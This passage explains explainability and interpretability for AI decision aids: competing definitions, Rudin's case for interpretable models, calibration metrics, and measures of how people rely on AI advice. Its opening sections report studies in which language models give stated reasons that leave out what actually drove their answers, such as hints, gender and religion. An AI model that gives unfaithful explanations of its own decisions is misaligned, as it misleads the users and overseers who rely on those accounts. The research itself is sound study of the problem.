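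Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, showed how an unmentioned hint can influence a model's answer through its reasoning. They took 40 pieces of reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and cut each off after its first sentence, its second, and so on. They pasted each fragment under the same question without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The longer the fragment, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had slightly biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". Every sentence may have helped produce the answer, so Zaman and Srivastava are right that this differs from inventing a reason afterwards. But a user who sees one explanation still needs to know what biased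 the reasoning, and would not learn it from the explanation.

#### Changing the facts of the case

Other researchers change facts that a real user might enter, since ordinary decision support contains no planted hints. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, already an old model, to choose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time and attributed the choice to age, skills and personal traits. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

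The same researchers removed facts one at a time from 30 medical exam questions and compared each fact's effect on the answer with how often the models' explanations cited it. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though with so few questions the ranges of uncertainty overlap heavily. In a question about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, the fact with the largest effect on Claude's answer was her mental state on arrival, which its explanations never mentioned. They almost always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

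Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a simpler version of this test with six models and 150 medical questions. Each model answered and listed clinical concepts as its reasons. The researchers then deleted these concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, and the researchers concluded that many of the stated reasons were rationalisations.

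That conclusion is too strong, because some accurate explanations fail the test. On the three-item triage score, a patient with all three findings scores 4. Deleting age or low blood pressure leaves 3 points, and deleting low oxygen leaves 2. The advice is still "admit" each time, so the test would count all three reasons as unused, although the score included them all. Well-supported answers will tend to do worse on this test than borderline ones. This may be why the rate was lower for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), and lowest on easy questions.

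In a larger study, *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, looking for influences that the models' stated reasons left out. Another model read some of the applications, proposed attributes that might affect the decision, and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute. The researchers flagged an attribute if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

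Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants described as belonging to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical financial details, the model treated the same ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer reading either explanation alone would have no reason to doubt it. Arcuschin and colleagues also found unmentioned effects of gender, race, fluency in English and formality of writing. They caution that the rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended attribute, and that some unmentioned factors could be legitimate. To test their method, they planted secret preferences in one model's instructions, and the method detected 85% of them.

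#### Predicting the next answer

An explanation can omit an influence of a few percentage points and still be informative about the main ones. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by asking whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. They used 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real records on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. A second model saw one case, the first model's answer to it, and a similar case. It predicted the first model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

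gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain would be 6/20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also improved people's predictions, though how much depended on how the researchers chose the follow-up questions.

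Even the best explanations achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and 5–15% of them misled all five of the predicting models. In one moral dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but it chose to swerve when the genders were swapped.

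Fidelity also seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. This may be true of a long dosage calculation, but it is less likely to be true of a yes-or-no judgement on a loan application, which a capable model could make without writing anything down. Asking for reasons may also change the decision, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), in which case the model explains a slightly different answer from the one it would otherwise have given.

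### Why accurate reasons can accompany wrong advice

Even if an explanation method had perfect fidelity, it would show only how the model produced its advice, not whether that advice was right for the patient. On the triage score, "low oxygen, 2 points" accurately and completely explains the result for every patient with that finding alone, including the 40% who do not need the bed.

An explanation can expose an error when it includes something the reader can check against knowledge the model lacks. For example, a physician may recognize that a reading cited in the explanation is wrong because the sensor slipped. If the reading is correct but the patient is one of the 40% whose outcome differs from the prediction, the explanation does not help the physician detect the error.

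A reason for an output is also not a statement of its uncertainty. "Low oxygen tipped the total" is true of a patient with 2 points, for whom the aid's confidence is 60%, and of one with 3 points, for whom it is 90%. Shapley contributions only divide up the number that the model produced. Anyone who knows that the average prediction is 26% can add the contributions of 14 and 50 to recover the 90%, but the contributions would be the same if the hospital found that just 70% of patients with a prediction of 90% needed admission.

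Reasons and confidence are easy to confuse in prose because a fluent argument sounds confident. Gani and colleagues therefore compare how decisive a model's wording is with estimates of its internal confidence. A language model could name exactly the findings that drove its advice and still express far more confidence than those findings gave it.

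## Conflicting definitions, and the case for interpretable models

A hospital that asks a vendor for an "explainable" triage aid could receive quite different products, depending on whose definition the contract follows. Most machine-learning researchers use "interpretability" for understanding a model's mechanism and "explainability" for accounts of its outputs. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency was revising in 2026, nearly reverses these definitions. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the output given the system's purpose. But to improve interpretability, NIST recommends describing why the system made a particular prediction, which most researchers would call an explanation.

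The Royal Society's policy briefing *Explainable AI* (2019) is closer to ordinary machine-learning usage. It uses "interpretable" to imply some understanding of how the technology works, and "explainable" to imply that a wider range of users can understand why or how it reached a conclusion. It also notes that people use these terms inconsistently. The Royal Society has since archived the briefing and warns that it may not reflect the Society's current position.

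The newest of these official texts is ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies. ISO/IEC used "explainability" as the umbrella term in a draft from March 2025, six months before publication. Under that draft, a system is explainable if a given audience can understand the reasons for its behaviour. "Intrinsic interpretability" is a narrower term, which means that a person can find the decision process in the model's own structure.

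Researchers also disagree on the definitions. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, quoted three conflicting pairs of definitions from earlier surveys and added their own. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, assigned "why" to interpretability and "how" to explainability, as NIST does. In the table, the questions for NIST and Rogha come from those sources, while the others follow from the definitions.

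| Source | Term | Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Explainability | An account of the system's mechanisms | How did the system decide? |
| | Interpretability | What the output means, given the system's purpose | Why did it decide this, and what does that mean for the user? |
| Royal Society | Interpretability | Some understanding of how the technology works | How does it work? |
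| | Explainability | A wider range of users can understand a conclusion | Why or how did it reach this conclusion? |
| ISO/IEC (draft) | Explainability | An audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | Why does it behave this way? |
| | Intrinsic interpretability | The model's structure shows its decision process intelligibly | Can a person read the process in the model itself? |
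| Rudin | Interpretability | The model's form makes it useful to someone or fits knowledge of the subject | How does the model work? |
| | Explainability | A second model accounts for a black box | What would account for these outputs? |
| Saeed and Omlin | Explainability | Insights that meet a particular audience's need | What does this audience need to know? |
| | Interpretability | How far those insights fit the audience's knowledge | Does the account make sense to them? |
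| Rogha | Interpretability | Understanding how inputs relate to outputs | Why this output? |
| | Explainability | Understanding the model's internal procedures | How did the model produce it? |

The choice of definition can have legal consequences. The ISO/IEC draft standard allows an explanation to express either a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a "justification", which is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part. Broniatowski (2021) points out in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that American credit rules require a lender that refuses an application to accurately describe the factors it considered. A justification could therefore count as an explanation under the draft standard and still break the credit rules.

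### The check-engine light

NIST published a report by Broniatowski and refers readers to it for the psychology behind NIST's use of the terms. He draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the same information at several levels of detail at once, from exact figures to a simple "gist". They prefer to decide using the least precise level that still makes a meaningful distinction. Someone planning a day at the beach might read a detailed hourly forecast and retain only "essentially no chance of rain".

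His shortest example is a car's check-engine light. The explanation is that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. The explanation helps the mechanic, but the driver can act sensibly without it.

Broniatowski applies the same distinction to a model that advises physicians on antibiotics. Suppose it estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial. An explanation would list the model's weights and the patient's symptoms, and show how they combine to give that figure. An interpretation would be that antibiotics are very unlikely to help and could cause side effects and promote resistance, so the physician should not prescribe them.

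This is a good argument for telling users what an output means for their decision, but the interpretation also contains value judgements. Rounding a 5–10% chance of bacterial infection down to "virtually nil" ignores as many as one patient in ten. Broniatowski accepts that an expert might still prescribe, for instance to a patient especially susceptible to such infections. The expert could make that exception more carefully if the software showed the figure as well as the gist.

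### Three cases

A physician might get advice from a published points score, a neural network that lists how much each input contributed, or software that displays only "70% likely to need admission".

| Source | Points score | Network with attributions | Bare "70% likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Explainable, and interpretable if the user knows what each total means | Partly interpretable, barely explainable | Interpretable if the user knows what 70% implies, but not explainable |
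| Royal Society | Both | Explainable if users understand the attributions | Neither |
| ISO/IEC (draft) | Both | Explainable, but not intrinsically interpretable | Neither |
| Rudin | Interpretable, and provides its own explanation | Explainable, but not interpretable | Neither |
| Saeed and Omlin | Both | Explainable, and interpretable if the inputs make sense to the user | Neither |
| Rogha | Both | Partly interpretable, but not explainable | Neither |

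The definitions differ most on the network with attributions. It is explainable under the ISO/IEC draft, but under Rogha's definitions it is only partly interpretable and not explainable. The points score rates well under every definition, although NIST's also requires a key explaining what the totals mean. Without one, a physician could calculate that a patient scores 3 but not know whether to admit her.

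NIST's definition is the only one under which a bare percentage is at all interpretable. A physician who knows that her hospital admits anyone with a probability above 50% knows what 70% means for her decision, even if she can't see why or how the system produced that figure. If a contract required only "interpretable" output in this sense, she might therefore receive just a number and an instruction for using it.

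### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Different vocabularies make it easy to miss what Rudin is objecting to. She has no quarrel with giving people reasons. She objects to using a black box for a high-stakes decision and relying on a separate explanation to make it acceptable. Her argument has six steps:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that imitates most of its behaviour.
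2. The imitation either matches the black box everywhere or it does not.
3. If it matches everywhere, it could replace the black box.
4. If it does not, it is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when.
5. A user who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box either.
6. An equally accurate interpretable model usually exists, so people should use that instead.

The argument depends heavily on the opening definition, which fits a simple model that imitates a network across all patients. It doesn't fit a counterfactual, which can state exactly how one change would alter the network's output for one patient without matching the network in every case.

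In another example, from Rudin's own paper, a lender's model might have hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of delinquent accounts. An applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that one, because it fully accounts for the refusal. The lender can be sure of this because the model is interpretable, but the explanation is still much smaller than the model.

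Rudin argues that counterfactuals are insufficient even when accurate. A refused applicant might qualify with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings, or with a job paying $500 more a week. The software has no information about which would be easier for him, and the answer may change once he starts trying. This matters less to a physician, who wants to check the advice rather than reverse it. But Rudin also points out that when a black box leaves out a relevant fact, the physician cannot easily judge how much that fact should raise or lower the risk.

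The claim that a perfect imitation could replace the black box is sound if the imitation is readable and covers every case, because the hospital could then run the imitation instead. Such imitations are probably rare. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, producing explanations that are both readable and faithful is computationally intractable. These proofs support Rudin, but results of this type usually concern the hardest cases, and her own rule-list software quickly solves in practice a problem that is intractable in general.

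Users have more protection from an imperfect imitation than Rudin suggests, because the software can compare the two models' outputs for each patient and withhold the explanation if they differ. With 90% agreement, ten patients in 100 would have no explanation, instead of one that contradicts the advice. This check cannot catch cases where both models give the same advice for different reasons, as in Rudin's example of a false explanation based on race. Oh also reports a proof that popular attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a neural network behaves.

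The risk also depends on who supplies the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as developers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, where the provider and recipient have opposing interests. A bank defending a refusal could choose whichever explanation is hardest to challenge. A hospital's own engineers have less reason to do this, but the company selling the software may have some.

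The weakest step is the one from distrusting an explanation to distrusting the black box. A hospital doesn't need an explanation to learn how often a model is right, because it can test the model on thousands of past patients. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note that knowing this can help clinicians justify following or overriding the advice. They add that approximate explanations can still be useful, citing a 2024 experiment in which heat maps raised the accuracy of radiologists working with AI by 4.7 percentage points. They argue that human experts, too, give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgements, and that people rely on them anyway.

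The comparison with human experts is less reassuring than it sounds, because a good justification may not show what would change the decision. Hatherley and colleagues themselves describe a manager who rejects an upgrade because of its cost, when his real concern is how it would affect his own role. The cost may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change his mind. Similarly, a physician who reads that low oxygen drove the advice will expect the advice to change if the oxygen reading is corrected. If the network was relying on something else, the advice might not change.

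Some philosophers compare explanations to the deliberate simplifications of science. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and that its theories and models commonly contain such distortions. Oh takes a similar view, provided that researchers acknowledge the approximations and test them. But a physicist who ignores friction knows what she has left out and can estimate how much it matters, whereas someone reading a list of attributions usually can't tell what is missing or how much it matters. Oh is also defending explanations in scientific discovery, where a researcher can test a promising idea in a new experiment, while a physician has to decide about the patient in front of her.

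### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

NIST warns that organisations might face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. This is puzzling under NIST's own definition of interpretability, because telling users what a prediction means does not make the prediction less accurate. The warning makes more sense if interpretability means that people can read the model's mechanism, but Rudin calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate.

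Rudin's best-known evidence is a comparison of COMPAS, the confidential court score, with the three-rule list for predicting arrest. The two had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on data from Broward County, Florida, though she does not give the percentages. The list is free, while COMPAS requires an expensive licence. Rudin sees no obvious way for a company to profit from the list, which may help explain why courts keep buying COMPAS.

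The comparison is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about machine learning in general. COMPAS is a hand-designed formula that is secret rather than complex, so matching it does not show that a short list of rules can match a neural network.

Rudin has better evidence for that broader claim. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one of them, an additive model, won a prize. In earlier work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. An interpretable model can therefore end up more accurate, because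 people can see what to fix.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Many different models will usually fit a limited set of records almost equally well, and her hypothesis is that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. The number of candidates can be very large. For example, there are more than four million ways to assign whole-number points from −10 to 10 to a five-item score. Equally accurate models may give different predictions for the same patient, so the choice between them could decide who gets a bed. Rudin regards the variety as an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them.

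All these examples use tabular data, which are records with meaningful columns such as age or number of missed payments. Rudin's case is strong for this kind of data. A hospital that wants to predict admissions from a dozen vital signs and test results should try a points score first, and ask for evidence that anything more complex does better. Rudin suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, regulators could ban black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

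Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, and that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound than for tabular data. For images, she proposes building some interpretability into the network. In one design, the network learns typical parts of each kind of bird from its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on, and the similarities are part of the calculation itself. A user can see that the network matched one throat to another, but may not know why the two scored as similar, because the scores still come from a deep network.

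Text is now the clearest exception to Rudin's 2018 statement that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Language models can read a referral letter or answer a clinician's question in prose, which a points score cannot do. The leading interpretability teams have stepped back from trying to explain completely how these models work, and no interpretable model has similar ability for open-ended advice.

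Developers can sometimes divide the task between a language model and a points score. The language model could extract findings from a patient's notes, such as an oxygen reading or living alone, and the score could combine them. The physician could then check the findings against the notes and add up the points herself. The language model might still miss something, but the physician would not have to trust it with the final calculation.

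### Using explanations with interpretable models

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that interpretability and explainability complement each other. Even a fully readable model leaves out information. Anscombe's quartet, for example, is a set of four small datasets that look completely different on a graph but produce almost the same straight-line model. Someone who saw only the line could not tell which dataset it came from, or whether a straight line was a sensible choice. A readable model also doesn't directly show which training examples influenced it most, or what change to a case would alter its output. Explanation methods can supply this information.

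An interpretable model also makes explanations easier to check. If the software adds a counterfactual to the triage score's advice, the physician can check the counterfactual by adding up the points. Leblanc argues that explanations of simpler models need less approximation, and cites a study in which attribution methods disagreed less when a model had fewer inputs. Checking a model for unfairness requires both reading its formula, to see how it uses each input, and examining statistics across many cases, to see whether it makes more errors for one group than another.

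This combination is possible only where a good interpretable model exists, but explanations are most in demand where there is no such model. A physician using an image network or a language model has no readable calculation to check the stated reasons against. Hatherley and colleagues therefore want hospitals to use other safeguards as well, including information about the system's reliability and training data, regular practice for clinicians in making decisions with AI, and close monitoring once the system is in use.

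## Calibrated confidence and calibrated trust

A physician can use a decision aid's confidence score even if nobody can understand the calculation behind its advice. How much the score helps depends on whether it matches how often the aid is right (calibrated confidence) and whether the physician's trust matches what the aid can do (calibrated trust).

Calibrated confidence and calibrated trust can each occur without the other. A physician who has learned that an overconfident aid is right about 90% of the time when it reports 99% confidence has calibrated trust in a miscalibrated aid. A colleague who ignores all software has miscalibrated trust in even an accurate, well-calibrated aid.

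### Measuring a model's calibration

Suppose the hospital can choose between three versions of the triage aid. All three give the same advice for the same 100 patients, and the advice is right for 78 of them. The versions differ only in the confidence they show on the screen.

| Version | Confidence for 60 patients (advice right for 54) | Confidence for 40 patients (advice right for 24) |
|---|---|---|
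| Original | 90% | 60% |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% |
| Flat | 78% | 78% |

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, a developer sorts past predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin, the developer takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right, and then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

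ECE = Σ (*nₖ* / *N*) × | accuracy in bin *k* − average confidence in bin *k* |

Here *nₖ* is the number of predictions in bin *k* and *N* is the total. The original version has an error of zero because its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. The overconfident version has an error of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.174, so its confidence is about 17 percentage points too high on average. The flat version has only one bin, in which confidence and accuracy are both 78%, so its error is also zero.

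The result depends on how the developer draws the bins, because opposite errors in the same bin cancel out. Suppose another version showed 80% for the first group and 75% for the second. With one bin per group, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. With a single bin for everything from 70% to 80%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 78%, so the measured error is zero.

The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins. It compares the confidence *cᵢ* of each prediction with the outcome *oᵢ*, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong:

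Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*cᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Lower scores are better. For the three versions, the calculations are:

| Version | Calculation | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (54 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Overconfident | (54 × 0.01² + 6 × 0.99² + 24 × 0.1² + 16 × 0.9²) / 100 | 0.191 | 0.174 |
| Flat | (78 × 0.22² + 22 × 0.78²) / 100 | 0.172 | 0 |

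Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. About two thirds of the overconfident version's score comes from the 16 patients for whom it gave wrong advice with 90% confidence.

### Resolution

The flat version is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a physician no idea which advice to doubt. It has no *resolution*, which is how far a system's confidence separates its right predictions from its wrong ones. Expected calibration error ignores resolution, while the Brier score includes it:

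Brier score = *p* (1 − *p*) − resolution + calibration penalty

The first term depends only on overall accuracy *p*. At 78% accuracy it is 0.172, which is the flat version's score. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. For the original version this is 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18², or about 0.022, which lowers its score to 0.150. The overconfident version has the same resolution because it separates the same two groups, but it also has a penalty of about 0.041 for the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy.

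A developer could therefore correct the overconfident version by relabelling 99% as 90% and 90% as 60%. The flat version does better on both measures, so a hospital choosing between the two by score alone would pick it, even though no relabelling could correct it.

Some researchers use "calibrated" in a way that mixes the two properties. In their experiment with logic puzzles, Fregosi and colleagues called a single piece of advice calibrated if it was right and shown with high confidence, or wrong and shown with low confidence. Under the frequency definition, a single piece of advice cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. The original triage aid gives wrong advice for six patients marked 90%, as it must to be calibrated. The experiment comes closer to comparing confidence that points users towards the right answers with confidence that points them away.

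### Chance and ignorance

A confidence of 60% can reflect chance in the outcome or gaps in the model's knowledge. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking et al., 2025) gives the example of a buyer who asks an aunt, an estate agent who works in the countryside, to value a luxury home in the city. She offers a wide range of prices, partly because similar homes sell for different amounts and partly because she has little experience of homes like this. The uncertainty from the variation in prices is called *aleatoric*, and the uncertainty from her inexperience is called *epistemic*.

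In the triage aid, patients whose only finding is low oxygen have a 60% chance of needing admission. Suppose this figure comes from 5,000 past patients, of whom 3,000 needed admission. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 59% to 61%. The hospital would know the rate very well but still couldn't predict which patients will need admission, so the uncertainty would be almost all aleatoric. If the figure came from five patients, of whom three needed admission, the physician would still see 60% on the screen, but the interval would run from about 15% to 95%.

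More records would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatoric uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues explain that adding a relevant input might reduce the aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if the aid also recorded whether patients lived alone, it could distinguish between some patients who now have identical inputs. But extra inputs generally increase epistemic uncertainty, because they leave fewer records in each group. Three yes-or-no findings divide the hospital's records into eight groups, and a fourth would divide them into 16.

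One way to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several slightly different models and compare their predictions for the same patient. If they all give about 60%, the uncertainty is probably aleatoric. If they range from 20% to 95%, the data are insufficient to determine the prediction, and much of the uncertainty is epistemic. These uncertainty estimates often need calibrating too.

The distinction matters because even a good calibration record covers only the kinds of patients in it. An aid tested on adults could have an expected calibration error of zero and still show unjustified confidence in its advice about a child. A physician who knew the uncertainty was epistemic could rely more on her own experience with such patients, if she had any. Holstein and colleagues ran two experiments on whether people respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty.

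### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The idea that a person's trust should be calibrated comes from research on automation, such as autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with examples of people relying on machines too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use the existing terms "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do.

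Earlier writers had defined trust variously as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See arranged these in a sequence taken from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape a person's trust in it, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic control and still not use it because she has no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit. Her workload and her confidence in her own ability also affect whether she uses it.

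Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and trust is a person's belief about that property. The review *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* makes this distinction and notes that researchers also use "warranted trust" and "appropriate trust" for a match between the two. Suppose the triage aid is right for 78 patients in 100 (its trustworthiness), the physician expects it to be right for 90 (her trust), and she follows it in half of the cases where they disagree (her reliance). She overtrusts the aid, but that alone does not show whether she relies on it too much.

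Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also apply resolution to people's trust. If the aid's accuracy varies from 60% to 90% between groups of patients, but the physician's trust varies only from 75% to 80%, her trust has poor resolution. It may match the aid's average accuracy and still be too high for some groups and too low for others.

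They also describe the *specificity* of trust. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each part of a system according to what that part can do. For example, a physician might trust the aid's advice about patients with breathing problems but not about those with head injuries. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the system, such as a drop in performance after a software update.

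This account is clear in theory but hard to test, because researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), participants rated statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Nobody can say whether a rating of 5 is too high for a system that is right 78% of the time. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asked users whether their trust matched the system's performance. It had no measure of that performance, and a person who overtrusts a system is likely to think the trust is justified.

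Questionnaires also predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for only about 18% of the variation between people. Many researchers have therefore stopped trying to measure trust as an attitude and instead measure what people do with the advice.

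### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that are now common. Both require participants to answer before and after they see the advice.

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

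Both leave out cases where the user's first answer matched the advice, since agreement may be a coincidence. This is reasonable, but it means they miss cases where wrong advice matches a physician's own mistake and could discourage her from rechecking it. Earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

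An example with 1,000 patients instead of 100 shows how the measures work. The physician alone is right for 70% of them, the aid is right for 78%, and their errors are independent, as before.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's first answer right | 546 | 154 |
| Physician's first answer wrong | 234 | 66 |

Suppose she corrects 162 of the 234 answers that only the aid got right, and keeps 112 of the 154 that only she got right. Her relative AI reliance is 162/234, or 69%, and her relative self-reliance is 112/154, or 73%. Including the 546 answers that both got right, she makes 546 + 162 + 112 = 820 right decisions, compared with 700 alone and 780 if she always followed the aid. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when a person with advice does better than either the person or the AI alone, so her reliance is appropriate. They add that other tasks may need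 other thresholds, such as legal or ethical ones.

Neither percentage means much without the other. A physician who never changes her mind has a relative self-reliance of 100% and a relative AI reliance of zero, and one who always follows the aid has the reverse. A physician who decides by tossing a coin scores about 50% on both. The two percentages add up to 100% for anyone whose switching is unrelated to who is right, so only a higher total suggests an ability to tell good advice from bad. The physician in the example has a total of 142%.

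In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was right for half of the reviews by design. Those who saw advice without explanations corrected 29.6% of their wrong answers after right advice and kept 71.9% of their right answers after wrong advice. They therefore gave up 28.1% of their right answers after wrong advice, almost the same rate at which they accepted right advice. This suggests that they were mostly just reluctant to change their minds, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as evidence that people could largely recognise wrong advice. This group's accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

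### Separating how much people rely from where they rely

The physician who made 820 correct decisions also rejected correct advice 72 times, which counts as under-reliance, and followed wrong advice 42 times, which counts as over-reliance. She may have been unable to avoid these errors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers should judge reliance by what a person could have known at the time.

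In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, so they would have gained by following it more often. Yet when researchers examine the mistakes, they find that people made most of them by accepting wrong advice, which the researchers call over-reliance. Under the usual approach, the same participants therefore appear to rely on the AI both too little and too much.

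Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when the person and the AI disagree. They compare this with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how often the person and the AI are each right in each situation, and picks the recommendation with the higher expected payoff. In the triage example, suppose the only clue is the confidence the original aid shows.

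| Disagreements | Aid right | Physician right |
|---|---|---|
| Marked 90% | 162 | 42 |
| Marked 60% | 72 | 112 |

The best rule is to follow the aid when it shows 90% and ignore it when it shows 60%. This gives 820 right decisions, so the physician in the example was already doing as well as anyone could. Her 114 mistakes in these disagreements came from limited information, not poor judgement.

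The framework measures other people's losses against this standard. The *baseline* is the better of always following the aid and never following it, which is 780 here. The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's result, 820, and the difference of 40 is the most that combining the two could add. An intermediate figure is the best result anyone could achieve while following the aid as often as this particular person does. The two losses are then

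reliance loss = (benchmark − best result at the person's level of reliance) / 40

discrimination loss = (best result at the person's level of reliance − actual result) / 40

Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

| Physician's rule | Disagreements in which she follows the aid | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
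|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it when it shows 90% | 204 of 388 | 820 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow it | 388 of 388 | 780 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow it in 204 cases picked at random | 204 of 388 | about 742 | 0 | about 1.95 |

The physician who picks cases at random relies on the aid exactly as often as she should, but does worse than the one who always follows it. She needs a way to tell when to rely on the aid, so a training course that taught her the right overall level of trust would not help her.

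With the flat version of the aid, even an ideal decision-maker cannot get beyond 780. With the overconfident version, a physician can still reach 820 if she has learned what its numbers really mean. If she takes them at face value, she will think the aid is better than she is in every case and always follow it, so she will reach only 780.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI of similar ability. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, as the original researchers had suspected, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants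 at spotting fake hotel reviews that using their own judgement could improve the results by almost nothing. A study like that can't show much about how people and AI complement each other.

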